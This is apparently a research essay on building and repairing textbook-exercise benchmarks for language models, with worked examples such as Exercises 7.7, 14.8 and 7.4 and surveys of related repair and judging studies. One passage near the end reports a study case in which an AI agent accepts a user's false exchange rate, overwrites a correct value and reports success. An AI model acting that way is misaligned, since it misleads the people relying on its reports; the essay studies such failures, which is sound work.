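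According to the log, the rewrite wrongly changed the indexing, and the change conflicts with the formula. The second claim is backwards, because the target statement agrees with the formula and conflicts with the grid. The suggested corners fit the grid but conflict with the formula, so a repair that changed only the corners would leave solvers with a false statement to prove. The suggestion to use the new indices "consistently" could include changing the formula, but a label of task drift would still lead people at later stages to blame the rewrite and miss that the source needed a correction.

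The boundary check could have caught this, but the prompt requires it only before accepting, so a reviewer who has chosen "revise" can skip it. It would be better to check the smallest case in the source, the target statement and the suggested fix, whatever the decision.

### When the book is wrong

The source text in the log for Exercise 7.7 looks condensed, so the first step is to check whether the formula printed in the book has the same indices, and the second is to look for published corrections. In *Errata (first edition)*, Nocedal and Wright give one set of corrections for the first printing of their textbook and another for the second and third, and explain how to tell the printings apart. A mistake may therefore be in one copy of a book and not in another. Long and colleagues list the book, chapter and exercise for each public item, and adding the printing would make these checks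 easier.

*Errata to the 3rd printing* (Carreira-Perpinan, 2010) is a reader's list of problems in the second edition of the same book. It doesn't include the indices in Exercise 7.7, but it does include Exercises 3.3, 3.4 and 6.1, which use the term "strongly convex function" although the book never defines it. A reviewer would rightly flag the undefined term, but the definition isn't in the book, so the builder would have to take it from another text and record which one.

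An older list by Carreira-Perpinan, for the first edition, includes errors that could mislead a dependency search. One exercise refers to "Exercise 3" but probably means Exercise 18.2. Another refers to an equation as "the problem (2.9)", which some students took to mean Exercise 2.9. A lookup program could make the same mistake and insert the wrong text, and the target statement would still look complete.

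Once it is clear that the source is wrong, the builder can correct it, keep it as it is or exclude it.

A rewrite that keeps a mistake from the original exercise is faithful, but if the mistake makes the statement false, no model can prove it. Keeping the mistake makes sense only if the grader also accepts a disproof. The item then tests whether a model notices errors, which is a different skill from proving theorems, and it needs to be described that way.

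A correction keeps the item in the benchmark, but the builder must choose which one to make. In Exercise 7.7 the builder could correct the formula's two indices so that it uses the true diagonals, or keep the indices and put $q$ points in each row. The first option is simpler, because the second also changes the side of each small square to $1/(q-1)$, which would require other changes to the formula. Either way, the builder should leave `problem` as printed and add the failing case, the correction and the reason for it to the record. Without this note, the next reviewer will compare the corrected formula with the source and report task drift.

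When nobody can tell what an exercise was intended to mean, it is best to exclude it. The benchmark then loses one exercise, whereas a wrong guess would add a made-up exercise and attribute it to the book.

The intended claim in Exercise 7.7 is clear enough to correct, but a CAM-Bench reviewer has no way to report an error in the source, since all four flags describe faults in the target statement. A fifth flag would let the reviewer report source errors and would put the exercise on hold until a person had looked at it.

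### Making the reviewer quote the source

The reviewer claimed that the rewrite of Exercise 7.7 had changed the indexing, but the only indices in the logged source are those in the formula, and they match the rewrite. Requiring the reviewer to quote the original indexing would have made this claim harder to make.

Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026), in *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, use this kind of requirement for models that judge formal translations. Before giving a verdict on a formal statement, the judge must copy out, word for word, the source passage it expresses. If there is no such passage, the judge writes NONE, which counts as a failure. To check the opposite direction, a model splits the source into separate claims, and for each claim another judge must copy out the matching part of the translation or write NONE.

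The method should carry over to target statements in ordinary language. When the reviewer looks for each of the source's conditions in the target statement, a NONE means a missing assumption. When the reviewer looks for each of the target statement's conditions in the source, a NONE means an unsupported addition, the defect that has no flag in CAM-Bench. When both quotations exist, the reviewer still has to decide whether they mean the same thing, and task drift would show up in that comparison.

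The source would have to include the recovered passages, or the positivity condition in Exercise 14.8 would count as an addition even after a correct repair. Conditions such as a nonzero denominator would need an exception, because books often leave them unstated. The prompt that Xu and colleagues use has such an exception, which allows a condition if it holds in every case the source covers. For example, if the source says that $p$ is prime, the translation may assume $p \ge 2$.

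A reviewer of textbook exercises should also quote a source passage for every condition, because a judge that gives one quotation for a whole statement can overlook an added premise. In one experiment on everyday reasoning, a model repairing a translation added the premise that $x$ is human, which was not in the source, and the judge accepted it. Xu and colleagues note that their judge can miss premises that are plausible by common sense, and suggest tracing each premise to the source.

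Splitting the source too finely causes a different problem. One exercise asks for a proof that, for a prime $p$ of the form $4t+1$, $a$ is a primitive root modulo $p$ if and only if $-a$ is. The model split it into three claims: $p$ is a prime of the form $4t+1$, $a$ is a primitive root, and $-a$ is a primitive root. This list omits the "if and only if". A translation with only one direction could match all three claims, so the task and the logical direction must still be checked separately.

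Quotations also need checking, since a model can misquote. *TenetBench* (2026), a Russian benchmark on professional ethics, required its judge to quote a fragment of the answer whenever it ruled that the answer broke a prohibition. Of 1,343 fragments, about 62% matched the answer exactly. Another 288 differed only in formatting, 133 were shortened or out of order, and 85 did not occur in the answer at all.

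A program can do this check, but mathematics needs a stricter match than ordinary prose. The program can safely ignore spacing and typesetting commands. If it tolerates other small differences, though, it might treat < and ≤ as the same, and that difference is enough to make the claim in Exercise 8.14 false. It should also reject changes in word order, because "if A then B" and "if B then A" contain the same words but mean different things.

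The program can then enforce the rule. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) describes a fact-checking system that accepts a verdict of "supported" or "refuted" only if the judge has cited at least one passage that it rated, with a confidence of at least 0.6, as evidence for that verdict. Otherwise the program changes the verdict to "not enough information". For textbook exercises, the program could similarly change any accept without valid quotations to a hold. This would stop a reviewer from accepting a statement without citing any evidence, though not from quoting the right passage and misreading it.

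## Repairing only what the review found

When the reviewing model marks a statement "revise", it gives a reason and suggests a correction. A model then rewrites the statement. A large part of CAM-Bench depends on these repairs, since the first review accepted only 410 of 1,550 exercises. There are usually several ways to make a false statement true, and most of them change the exercise, so the repairing model needs strict rules.

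### What a repair may change

Long and colleagues let the model edit only the target statement, so the other four stored versions of the exercise stay unchanged. A model that could also edit the printed exercise might remove a mismatch by changing the book's text. Keeping the intermediate versions also preserves evidence of where a fault was introduced.

The model is responsible for checking that it has changed nothing else, but it can easily lose a minus sign when recopying a page of formulas. A program could prevent such errors more reliably by taking only the new target statement from the model's output and keeping the stored copies of everything else.

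Within the target statement, the model may:

- restore an assumption that the source supports;
- add a missing definition or make a vague one precise;
- write out a dependency that the search has already recovered;
- make the notation consistent;
- turn a question into a theorem.

A reviewer can check the first three edits against a passage in the book, and the fourth shouldn't change the meaning. The last is riskier because an exercise that asks for an explanation has no conclusion to put in a theorem, so the model has to write one.

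The forbidden edits would each do a different kind of harm:

| Forbidden edit | Why it does harm |
|---|---|
| Adding an assumption without support | It can make a false claim true by cutting out the cases where it fails. |
| Inventing a missing dependency | The benchmark would attribute made-up text to the book. |
| Weakening or strengthening the claim | A weaker claim may leave out the hard part, and a stronger one may be false. |
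| Changing what the solver has to prove | A score on the item would no longer describe the book's exercise. |
| Adding a hint or a proof strategy | The item gets easier, although the claim stays the same. |
| Correcting anything the review did not raise, including style | The next reviewer has more text to check, and every edit is another chance to go wrong. |

The last ban has the drawback that a repairing model must leave any second defect it detects for the next review to find. The ban makes sense only if narrow edits do less damage than broad ones, which experiments need to test.

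Exercises on hold can also go to repair, but only if they were held because of an unsuitable form or an unreadable review. For an unsuitable form, the source must also support what Long and colleagues call a conservative reformulation. An exercise with a missing dependency stays out unless the missing text is found in a verified source.

### Exercise 14.8

The repair of Exercise 14.8 added five words. The exercise asks for a proof that the following matrix is nonsingular if and only if $A$ has full row rank, meaning that no row of $A$ is a combination of the others:

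$$\begin{bmatrix} 0 & A^T & I \\ A & 0 & 0 \\ S & 0 & X \end{bmatrix}$$

$X$ and $S$ are diagonal matrices. Call their diagonal entries $x_i$ and $s_i$. The matrix is singular if it sends some nonzero vector to zero. Splitting that vector into three parts, $u$, $\lambda$ and $v$, gives three equations:

$$A^T\lambda + v = 0, \qquad Au = 0, \qquad Su + Xv = 0.$$

The first rewrite put no condition on the diagonal entries, and the reviewing model refuted it with $X = S = 0$.

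If all the $x_i$ and $s_i$ are positive, the claim is true. Suppose that $A$ has full row rank and that $u$, $\lambda$ and $v$ satisfy the equations. Multiplying the first equation by $u^T$ gives $(Au)^T\lambda + u^Tv = 0$, and since $Au = 0$, this leaves $u^Tv = 0$. The third equation gives $v_i = -(s_i/x_i)\,u_i$ for each $i$. Putting this into $u^Tv = 0$ and changing the sign gives

$$\sum_i \frac{s_i}{x_i}\,u_i^2 = 0.$$

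Every coefficient in the sum is positive, so $u = 0$. Then $v = 0$, and the first equation becomes $A^T\lambda = 0$. The rows of $A$ are independent, so $\lambda = 0$ as well, and the matrix is nonsingular.

The converse holds without any condition on $X$ or $S$. If $A$ does not have full row rank, there is a nonzero $\lambda$ with $A^T\lambda = 0$. This $\lambda$, together with $u = 0$ and $v = 0$, is a nonzero solution to all three equations, so the matrix is singular.

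The reviewing model suggested requiring strictly positive diagonal entries, but it added "equivalently invertible diagonal matrices". The two conditions are not equivalent. A diagonal matrix is invertible whenever none of its diagonal entries is zero, so negative entries are allowed, and with negative entries the claim can fail. Take

$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \quad X = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \quad S = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

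$A$ has full row rank, and both diagonal matrices are invertible. But $u = (1, -1)$, $\lambda = 1$ and $v = (-1, -1)$ satisfy all three equations:

$$A^T\lambda + v = (1,1) + (-1,-1) = 0, \quad Au = 1 - 1 = 0, \quad Su + Xv = (1,1) + (-1,-1) = 0.$$

The matrix is therefore singular. The repairing model would have replaced one false theorem with another if it had followed the looser part of the suggestion.

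The second false theorem would also have been harder to catch. Long and colleagues require the repairing model to test edge cases such as empty sets and zero values, and the counterexample has no zeros on either diagonal. Random numbers wouldn't help either. For $A = [1\;\;1]$, the matrix is singular exactly when

$$s_1x_2 + s_2x_1 = 0,$$

and randomly chosen values will almost never satisfy that equation exactly. An attempt at the proof does expose the problem, because it breaks down where the coefficients $s_i/x_i$ have to be positive. A reviewer who suggests a condition should therefore sketch the proof that uses it.

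The published repair uses the correct condition. It inserts "with strictly positive diagonal entries" and changes nothing else, so a file comparison shows the whole repair at a glance. Other edits would have removed the zero-matrix counterexample too:

| Possible repair | Is the result true? | Is it faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| Require positive diagonal entries | yes | yes, the chapter assumes this |
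| Require $X$ and $S$ to be identity matrices | yes | no, it covers only one case |
| Keep only "if the matrix is nonsingular, $A$ has full row rank" | yes | no, half of the claim is gone |
| Require every ratio $s_i/x_i$ to be positive | yes | no, the claim is more general than the book's |
| Require $X$ and $S$ to be invertible | no | no |

Four of the five repaired statements are true, so checking for truth would not have identified the right one. Nothing in the exercise calls for the fourth, though it is probably harmless, like the extra generality in Exercise 7.2.

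### When the sources conflict

The repairing model works from the review and several versions of the exercise, which may disagree. Long and colleagues rank them:

1. `problem`, the printed exercise, which defines the task.
2. The review's reason and suggested corrections, which define what needs repair.
3. `problem_standardized_math`, for structure that is already in order.
4. `problem_clean`, as a guide to which parts of the textbook's narrative to leave out.
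5. `problem_with_context`, only where it is needed to resolve an ambiguity.

The printed exercise has to come first, because the next review judges the statement against it. Putting the review second limits the repair to the defects the review found. The recovered context probably comes last because it is long, and a model that could use it freely might add material that nobody asked for.

Exercise 14.8 shows a weakness in this order. The printed sentence doesn't mention $X$ or $S$, so it can't settle which condition they need. The next source, the review, contains two conditions, one of them wrong. The chapter's own assumption would settle the matter, but if the search recovered it, it is in the lowest-ranked source. The model may look there to resolve an ambiguity, but "positive, equivalently invertible" looks like one condition worded two ways, not an ambiguity.

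It would be safer to give passages copied from the book the same rank as the printed exercise, above the review. The review would still determine what needs repair, but the wording would come from the book. The next reviewer could also check the new condition against the copied passage.

If the printed exercise and the review conflict, Long and colleagues tell the model to preserve the intent of the exercise and follow the repair instructions. It can't do both when the instructions are wrong. For example, the suggestion for Exercise 7.7 corrected the corners of the grid squares, which contradicted the formula in the source.

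The model also has no good way to report that its own repair is false. Long and colleagues tell it to produce a counterexample if an edge case fails, but forbid it to output a reason or any commentary. The model should be able to return the statement unrepaired, with an explanation.

### Exercise 7.4

Exercise 7.4 was on hold because of its form, and its repair is much harder to defend. The book's question is how to cut the storage of a certain minimization method in half "if the basic matrix is kept fixed". For a function of $n$ variables, the method needs an approximation $B_k$ to the matrix of second derivatives. When $n$ is a million, that matrix is far too large to store. The method instead stores the last $p$ steps as the columns of a matrix $S_k$ and the matching changes in gradient as the columns of $Y_k$. A formula in the book then builds the approximation from a simple starting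 matrix $B_0$:

$$B_k = B_0 + Q_k M_k^{-1} Q_k^T, \qquad Q_k = Y_k - B_0 S_k.$$

$M_k$ is a small symmetric matrix with $p$ rows and $p$ columns. Write $s_i$ and $y_i$ for the stored steps and gradient changes, numbered from oldest to newest, and $q_i = y_i - B_0 s_i$ for the columns of $Q_k$. On and below the diagonal, the entries of $M_k$ are

$$s_i^T y_j - s_i^T B_0 s_j = s_i^T q_j.$$

This formula is the key to the exercise because it gives the new row of $M_k$ from only the new step and the columns of $Q_k$. The method can therefore store $Q_k$ and $M_k$ and discard $S_k$ and $Y_k$. With a million variables and ten stored steps, this reduces storage from 20 million numbers to 10 million plus 100. $B_0$ must stay fixed because changing it would require the old $s_j$ and $y_j$ to recompute every column of $Q_k$.

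The first target statement kept the instruction to explain how this works. It also had an indexing fault, because it numbered the columns of $Q_k$ from the first step, while $S_k$ and $Y_k$ hold only the latest steps. After ten steps with room for only three, the first column of $Q_k$ came from step 0 by one definition and from step 7 by another. The repair fixed the indexing, which the rules clearly allowed.

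It also replaced the request for an explanation with an identity to prove. For $i > j$, and with the indices simplified, the identity is

$$s_i^T y_j = s_i^T q_j + s_i^T B_0 s_j.$$

The proof takes one line. By definition $y_j = q_j + B_0 s_j$, and multiplying both sides by $s_i^T$ gives the result.

The repaired text then gives the false conclusion that the method can halve its storage by storing $S_k$ and $Q_k$ instead of $S_k$ and $Y_k$. $Q_k$ is exactly as large as $Y_k$, so the method would store 20 million numbers either way in the example above.

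Long and colleagues present this repair as an example of what constrained repair should allow, and there are reasons to agree. Lean can't grade an explanation, so without some reformulation the exercise would have to be dropped. The identity is closely related to the calculation in the full solution, and the repair adds no mathematical assumptions. $Q_k$ also comes from the book, though from the exercise's hint, which the model was supposed to discard.

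The case for calling it task drift seems stronger. The book's reader has to work out what to store, but the repaired version supplies an answer, and that answer is wrong. The identity also holds for any matrix $B_0$, whether or not it stays fixed from step to step, so the exercise's one assumption isn't needed for the proof. A model could prove the identity without knowing anything about storage. Long and colleagues' definition of task drift includes replacing the source task with a similar but different statement.

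A better theorem would be that the next $Q$ and $M$ can be computed from the current ones and the newest step and gradient change. This update uses the fixed $B_0$ and makes the saving possible. The theorem would still reveal what to store, so the construct-then-prove approach of Yang and colleagues would be more faithful. With their approach, the solver would have to supply the stored quantities, the update rule and the proof.

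The builder would also have to define storage carefully. A real number in Lean has unlimited precision, so a solver could in principle encode a whole list of numbers in one. Limiting how many numbers the method stores would therefore achieve little unless the update rule could use only ordinary arithmetic. If that is too much work for one exercise, the exercise should stay on hold.

### Expert repairs to Humanity's Last Exam

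Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many subjects, each with a reference answer. After other researchers reported errors in it, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the whole set in *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts judged the question, the answer and the written solution separately. Several models also tried each question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. Agreement among the models did not count as proof that an answer was right. This first stage left 668 questions unchanged.

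Two teams of experts worked independently on each question that seemed repairable. Each team corrected the question first, then the solution, then the answer, and kept notes on its changes. In-house experts then chose one version or combined the two, with as few edits as possible. A repair had to preserve what the question was meant to test, and the teams could declare a question beyond repair. The experts revised 1,143 questions. The other 689 remain in the release as "uncertain", each with a note on the source of the doubt and the kind of expert who might resolve it.

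Two independent repairs would have helped with Exercise 14.8. If one reviewer had written "positive" and the other "invertible", the difference would have led someone to check whether the two conditions are equivalent. Agreement would have been less informative, since both reviewers could have made the same mistake.

Zhai and colleagues also require positive evidence that a question is sound before they keep it, whereas a CAM-Bench reviewer may accept a statement after finding nothing wrong with it. They reason that a flawed question distorts comparisons between models, while leaving out a good one mainly makes the benchmark smaller.

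They sort defects into 19 types, with five for the question, ten for the written solution and four for the answer. Some of the question types match CAM-Bench's flags. "Missing information", for example, covers missing assumptions. Others describe mistakes in the original question that CAM-Bench has no flag for, such as a false factual premise. No type covers task drift, because the experts started from the original questions and not from a model's rewrite. In every subject, the most common answer defect by far was a wrong answer.

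Minimal edits don't always settle what a question was meant to test. In speculative decoding, a draft model speeds up a target language model by proposing words that the target accepts or rejects. One question was how often the target accepts when the same model plays both roles. The original answer was "slightly less than always", because the two roles use different routines on the graphics chip and round numbers differently. The repaired answer is "always", which is correct in theory. But the original solution mentions those routines, so its author may have meant to ask what happens on real hardware. If so, changing only the answer changed the task. Adding "in exact arithmetic" to the question would have removed the ambiguity.

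The repairs had a large effect on scores. Zhai and colleagues report results for seven models on the text-only questions:

| Questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All text-only questions | 20–40% | 29–48% | 8–12 |
| Those with a changed question or answer | 8–20% | 43–52% | 30–40 |

The two rows are consistent if roughly a quarter of the text-only items had a changed question or answer. The overall ranking of the models hardly changed, apart from one tie being broken. On the changed items alone, GPT-5.2 rose from third place to first.

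Higher scores don't prove the repairs were right. Some increase was almost certain, since a model that had correctly disagreed with a wrong answer key now gets credit. Models could also suggest repairs after seeing earlier models' answers, so some new answers may lean towards what models tend to say. The experts made the final decision, which limits this risk, but the evidence for a repair has to come from their reasons.

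### A looser rule for new questions

Islam and colleagues, at the Vector Institute in Canada, repair newly written questions, which have no printed exercise to match. One model designs each question and another checks it. If only the file format is wrong, the designing model must keep the question's exact wording. If the content is wrong, the designing model may change the question, the options and the correct answer, but it must keep the concept, stay within the chapter and preserve the question's level on Bloom's taxonomy, a scale of mental skills that runs from recalling facts to creating something new.

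| | CAM-Bench | *HLE-Verified* | New questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must stay the same | the exercise's assumptions, task and conclusion | what the question is meant to test | the concept and the level of skill |
| What may change | the target statement, where the review found a defect | the question, solution and answer, as little as possible | the question, options and answer |
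| Who repairs it | a model | two expert teams, then in-house experts | the model that wrote it |
| What happens if repair fails | the exercise stays out | the question is labelled uncertain | the question is discarded after three retries |

Under the looser rule, a model could repair Exercise 14.8 by making $X$ and $S$ identity matrices. The question would still be about the same concept, and nobody would claim it came from the book.

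But the designing model may not simplify a question into one that needs a lower level of skill, and CAM-Bench's rules don't cover this. A similar rule would have given a reviewer good grounds to reject the repair of Exercise 7.4, because substituting a definition takes much less skill than devising a storage scheme. The reviewer would have to judge the skill by the work involved rather than by the verb, because Bloom's taxonomy puts "explain" near the bottom of the scale.

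In random samples of the finished questions, experts found that the marked answer was wrong for 3 of 100 questions on machine learning, 0 of 80 on corporate finance and 0 of 22 on personal finance. The personal finance sample is too small to be reassuring, since a set with 10% wrong answers would produce an error-free sample of that size about one time in ten. These rates are also weak evidence about repair, because about nine in ten of the accepted machine-learning questions were accepted without repair. All three errors involved a missing or misapplied constant or scaling factor in a theorem or bound. A constrained repair can fix local defects like these if a reviewer notices them.

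## Whether narrow repairs do less damage than free rewriting

Long and colleagues report how many statements passed the next review after constrained repair, but they have no unconstrained repairs to compare them with, so their figures can't show whether the constraints helped. In a direct test, a model would make two repairs of each of the 211 statements that the first review marked "revise", one under the constraints and one with permission to rewrite anything. Mathematicians who didn't know which repair was which would then compare both with the book.

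Until someone runs that test, the case for the limits rests on studies of other tasks. One claim is that a model introduces fewer errors when it edits less text. The other, which has better evidence, is that a reviewer catches the remaining errors more easily when the text around them hasn't changed.

### One changed word in rewritten prose

Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, took 80 passages of 47 to 262 words and changed the meaning of one sentence in each. Of these edits, 40 changed how possible or necessary something was, 29 changed a frequency or quantity ("some streams" became "all streams"), and 11 changed precision ("roughly 1.5 percent" became "exactly 1.5 percent"). Four models then judged whether the passage still had its original meaning, under three conditions:

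- *Bare edit:* the judge saw the passage with only that one change.
- *Rewrite:* another step came first, in which the model Gemma 4 31B reworded every other sentence. Its instructions were to keep all the other claims and to copy the changed sentence word for word.
- *Rewrite with checklist:* the judge saw the same rewritten text but had more detailed instructions.

The right verdict was always to reject. The table gives the number of passages that each judge wrongly approved, out of those with a usable verdict:

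| Judge | Bare edit | Rewrite | Rewrite with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |

Kaliutau measured the effects on passages that had a usable verdict in both conditions compared. Rewriting the surrounding prose raised DeepSeek's rate of wrong approvals by 60.0 percentage points, Gemma's by 35.1, Qwen's by 34.2 and GLM's by 23.3. No judge approved a bare edit but rejected its rewritten version.

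Under the checklist, the judges had to examine every factual claim, qualification, negation, quantifier and causal claim, and reject any version that changed how certain a claim was, even if the gist was the same. The checklist cut DeepSeek's wrong approvals by 76.0 points, Gemma's by 54.5, Qwen's by 34.2 and GLM's by 24.0.

The judges sometimes noticed the change and approved the rewrite anyway. In one passage, "We often mistake familiarity for understanding" had become "We always mistake familiarity for understanding". DeepSeek rejected the bare edit but approved the rewrite, even though its explanation mentioned a "minor" shift from "often" to "always". With the checklist, it rejected the same rewrite. Of Qwen's 27 explanations for wrongly approving a rewrite, 13 contain both the old word and the new one. The instructions therefore have to state that a changed quantifier matters.

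Kaliutau's results call for some caution because the study used one rewriting model and a single annotator chose the edits. Five of the eight comparisons also fell short of Kaliutau's own standards for complete data or control results, though none of the effects would reverse, whatever the missing verdicts were.

A larger gap is that the audit didn't test whether the checklist makes judges reject valid paraphrases. The only acceptable versions in the audit were the original passages with a heading added, so a judge could have rejected every paraphrase and still scored perfectly. The checklist may have made GLM too strict, since GLM accepted 74 of 78 harmless headings without it and 69 of 77 with it.

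A review of 24 of the rewrites found a possible change of meaning, besides the planted edit, in 20. Most of these changes should have given the judges more grounds for rejection, so they don't explain the extra approvals, although in one case the rewrite softened the planted edit by adding an exception to "always". The result also bears on the first claim, because the rewriting model seems to have altered something in most passages even though it was told to keep every other claim. However, it had to reword every sentence, and a model repairing an exercise without limits would probably leave more of the text unchanged.

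How much of this applies to textbook exercises depends on the reviewer. Changing "some" to "all" is as damaging in mathematics as in prose, but CAM-Bench's review prompt already lists quantifiers, domains and logical direction. Its reviewer is therefore more like the four judges in the table's last column, three of which approved at most one altered passage. Kaliutau didn't test the bare edits with the checklist, so we can't tell from the audit whether a narrow edit still helps a judge that has a checklist.

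Whatever the prompt, a narrow repair still has the advantage of changing less of the text. A file comparison marks only five words for the five-word repair of Exercise 14.8. It would mark most of a rewritten passage, because typically only about a fifth of the word sequence matched the original, even excluding the changed sentence.

### What models change by accident

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures accidental damage by having models make an edit and then undo it. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into files by type of expense, then merges them back in date order in a new session. If it makes no mistakes, the result matches the original ledger. A program scores how much of the original content survives.

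After ten such round trips, the three strongest of the 19 models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4) had lost 25% of the content on average. Newer models may lose less. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the frontier models mostly altered it. Altered content is the greater worry for exercises, because a statement with < in place of ≤ looks complete, whereas a deleted condition may leave a visible gap.

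The losses were also uneven. Round trips that lost at least ten points accounted for about 80% or more of the total damage, while many others did almost no damage. A builder who checks only a few repairs could therefore easily miss the bad ones.

The 25% figure doesn't apply directly to textbook exercises. The documents in the main experiment were 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and each came with a larger set of irrelevant files. Most exercises are shorter and are rewritten only a few times. In a separate test, GPT 5.4 kept 97.3% of the content of 1,000-token documents after one round trip, compared with 90.1% for 10,000-token documents.

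This experiment gives mixed evidence on whether narrower edits do less damage. Tasks that reorganized a whole document did more damage than local ones, which fits the case for limiting repairs, but these were different tasks, not wide and narrow ways of doing the same one. Laban and colleagues also gave four models file-editing tools that let them change one part of a file without writing out the rest. With the tools, the models lost another 6 points on average. They often used the tools to write out whole files anyway, so the result shows only that making narrow edits possible isn't enough to reduce the damage.

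Asking for a narrow edit isn't enough either. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (2026) tested twelve models on 200 programming tasks that required only deletions. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded on 79.0%. The most common failure was leaving some unwanted code in place, but GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.2 more often removed the right code but also deleted or changed something else. A model could make either mistake when removing an unsupported condition from an exercise.

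A program can prevent the second mistake if the repairing model returns only the phrase to replace and its replacement, and the program makes the substitution in the stored text. Every other symbol then stays the same, because the model never copies it. The next reviewer would still have to check that the replacement is right and that nothing unwanted remains.

### Clear questions that lose their source

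Models can also repair a text until it is clear and complete but no longer faithful to the original. In *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model combined poor training examples, each an instruction with a response, into better ones. The model checked each result for missing information, unclear questions and indirect answers. Each failure triggered a specific repair instruction, and the model could make at most two new attempts at each of two stages.

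The process produced 54,888 examples. In a manual audit of 30 of them against their sources, the results were:

| Criterion | Passed, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| The question is clear | 28 |
| The context is complete | 28 |
| The example properly integrates its sources | 20 |
| The answer is faithful and consistent | 18 |
| The example meets all five criteria, including overall usability | 14 |

The audit has no category for task drift. Source integration comes closest, and a third of the examples failed it. Eleven of the 13 examples that paired texts from different groups of similar texts passed, compared with 9 of the 17 that combined several texts from one group. With so few cases, the difference may be due to chance, but it is a reason to look closely at exercises that needed many dependencies.

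The study has no narrow-repair version for comparison, and merging several examples is more likely to cause drift than restoring one condition. Drift also matters less in training data. Two of the models did better on average across five benchmarks after training on the new examples than after training on the old ones, despite the faults. Drift is a bigger problem in a benchmark, because a question that is clear but changes the task tests the wrong exercise. The audit also shows that listing defects with a repair for each does not by itself keep a text close to its source.

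### Better diagnosis or a narrower edit

The largest measured reduction in repair damage comes from *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026), a study that improved the diagnosis. Models translated problems from ordinary language into formal specifications that a program called a solver can solve. A specification can run without errors and still describe the wrong problem, just as a Lean statement can compile and still be false.

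One study compared two ways to repair a model's first draft of a specification. In one, the model reviewed and rewrote its own specification. In the other, called DRAGO, ordinary programs looked for defects, and the model rewrote the specification only if they found any. The programs checked that the specification had the required structure, ran the solver in different ways to locate conflicts, and checked details such as the number of objects against the original problem.

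One problem was the puzzle of ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river. The model's draft had eight crossings, which would return the boat to its starting bank, but it also required the boat to finish on the other side. The solver reported only that there was no solution. DRAGO removed one block of rules at a time and got a solution only when it removed the rule that the boat changes banks on each crossing. Deleting that rule permanently would have ruined the puzzle, but the finding led the model to the real fault, the number of crossings, which it reduced to seven.

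DRAGO accepts a rewrite only if the new version still runs, the programs find less wrong with it than before, and it passes further checks against weakening the problem. Otherwise, DRAGO keeps the old version.

In one round of repair based on its own diagnosis, the model broke 1,006 of 8,559 initially correct specifications (11.8%), more than it fixed. With DRAGO, it broke 110 of 8,528 (1.3%). False alarms explain much of the difference. In a sample of logic problems, the self-reviewing model flagged 90.6% of the correct specifications, while DRAGO flagged 42.6%. The acceptance rule then blocked 94.6% of the rewrites that would have broken a correct specification.

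Vaccarino and colleagues also tested the diagnosis and the acceptance rule separately, measuring the share of problems that ended with the right answer. When both methods used the rule, this share was 7.1 percentage points higher on average with DRAGO's diagnosis than with the model's. Removing the rule from DRAGO lowered the share by 5.1 points on logic problems, 1.8 on constraint problems and 0.9 on planning problems. Adding the rule to the model's self-review raised it by only 1.1 points.

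None of these comparisons isolates the effect of edit width. In every version, the model returns a complete new specification. DRAGO instructs the model to make targeted changes, but always provides the better diagnosis as well, so the separate effect of that instruction is unknown. The study is therefore good evidence for confirming that a defect is real before repairing it and for checking the result afterwards, but much weaker evidence for banning wider edits.

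A narrow edit can do harm if the diagnosis is wrong. In an example from *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), a user falsely tells an AI agent that an approved exchange rate has moved from 0.92 to 0.88. GPT-5.6 Sol has the number changed, confirms that nothing else in the file is different, and reports success, even though the edit replaced a correct rate with a wrong one.

DRAGO's checks carry over only partly to exercises in ordinary language, because no solver can run them. A program could still find leftover reference numbers and undefined symbols, and it could test some formulas on small cases. It would be less help with missing assumptions, which DRAGO also misses. One of its logic problems lists six types of wild turkey and rules out five of them for a turkey called Tom. The model specified that each type is a wild turkey but not that every wild turkey is one of the six, so Tom's type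 didn't follow. The specification ran normally, and DRAGO found nothing to repair.

### Free rewriting with a proof at the end

A builder could also let the model rewrite freely and put all the effort into checking what comes out. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RePro*, do this for GSM8K and for MATH, a set of harder school and competition problems. Their aim is to produce new versions that a model can't have memorized, so they change numbers, conditions and settings on purpose. The process has four steps:

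1. A model rewrites the problem, then screens out versions that are unclear or impossible.
2. A second model translates the new problem into Lean. A checking model compares the two versions three times, and all three verdicts must be "consistent".
3. A third model searches for a proof, which Lean checks.
4. A model extracts the answer from the proof and confirms that it is the quantity the problem asks for.

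All the remaining problems were clear and solvable and had correct answers. With three earlier rewriting methods, 80% to 87% of the answers were correct on MATH and 87% to 95% on GSM8K. Zhou and colleagues also had people audit 2,400 rewritten problems from all four methods, and the auditors' judgments agreed fully with the automatic results.

However, the process fails on some problems, and more often on harder ones. It produced a usable rewrite for 88.31% of the GSM8K problems but only 59.16% of the MATH problems. A builder who keeps only what the prover can solve therefore ends up with an easier benchmark. Better provers and more attempts reduce the loss. On GSM8K, the yield was 76.21% with one proof attempt and 88.31% with three.

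For textbook exercises, the greater difficulty is that a proof doesn't show that the exercise is faithful to the original. For example, the version of Exercise 14.8 with identity matrices and many reversed implications would pass. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that even the match between the problem and its Lean version depends on a model's judgment.

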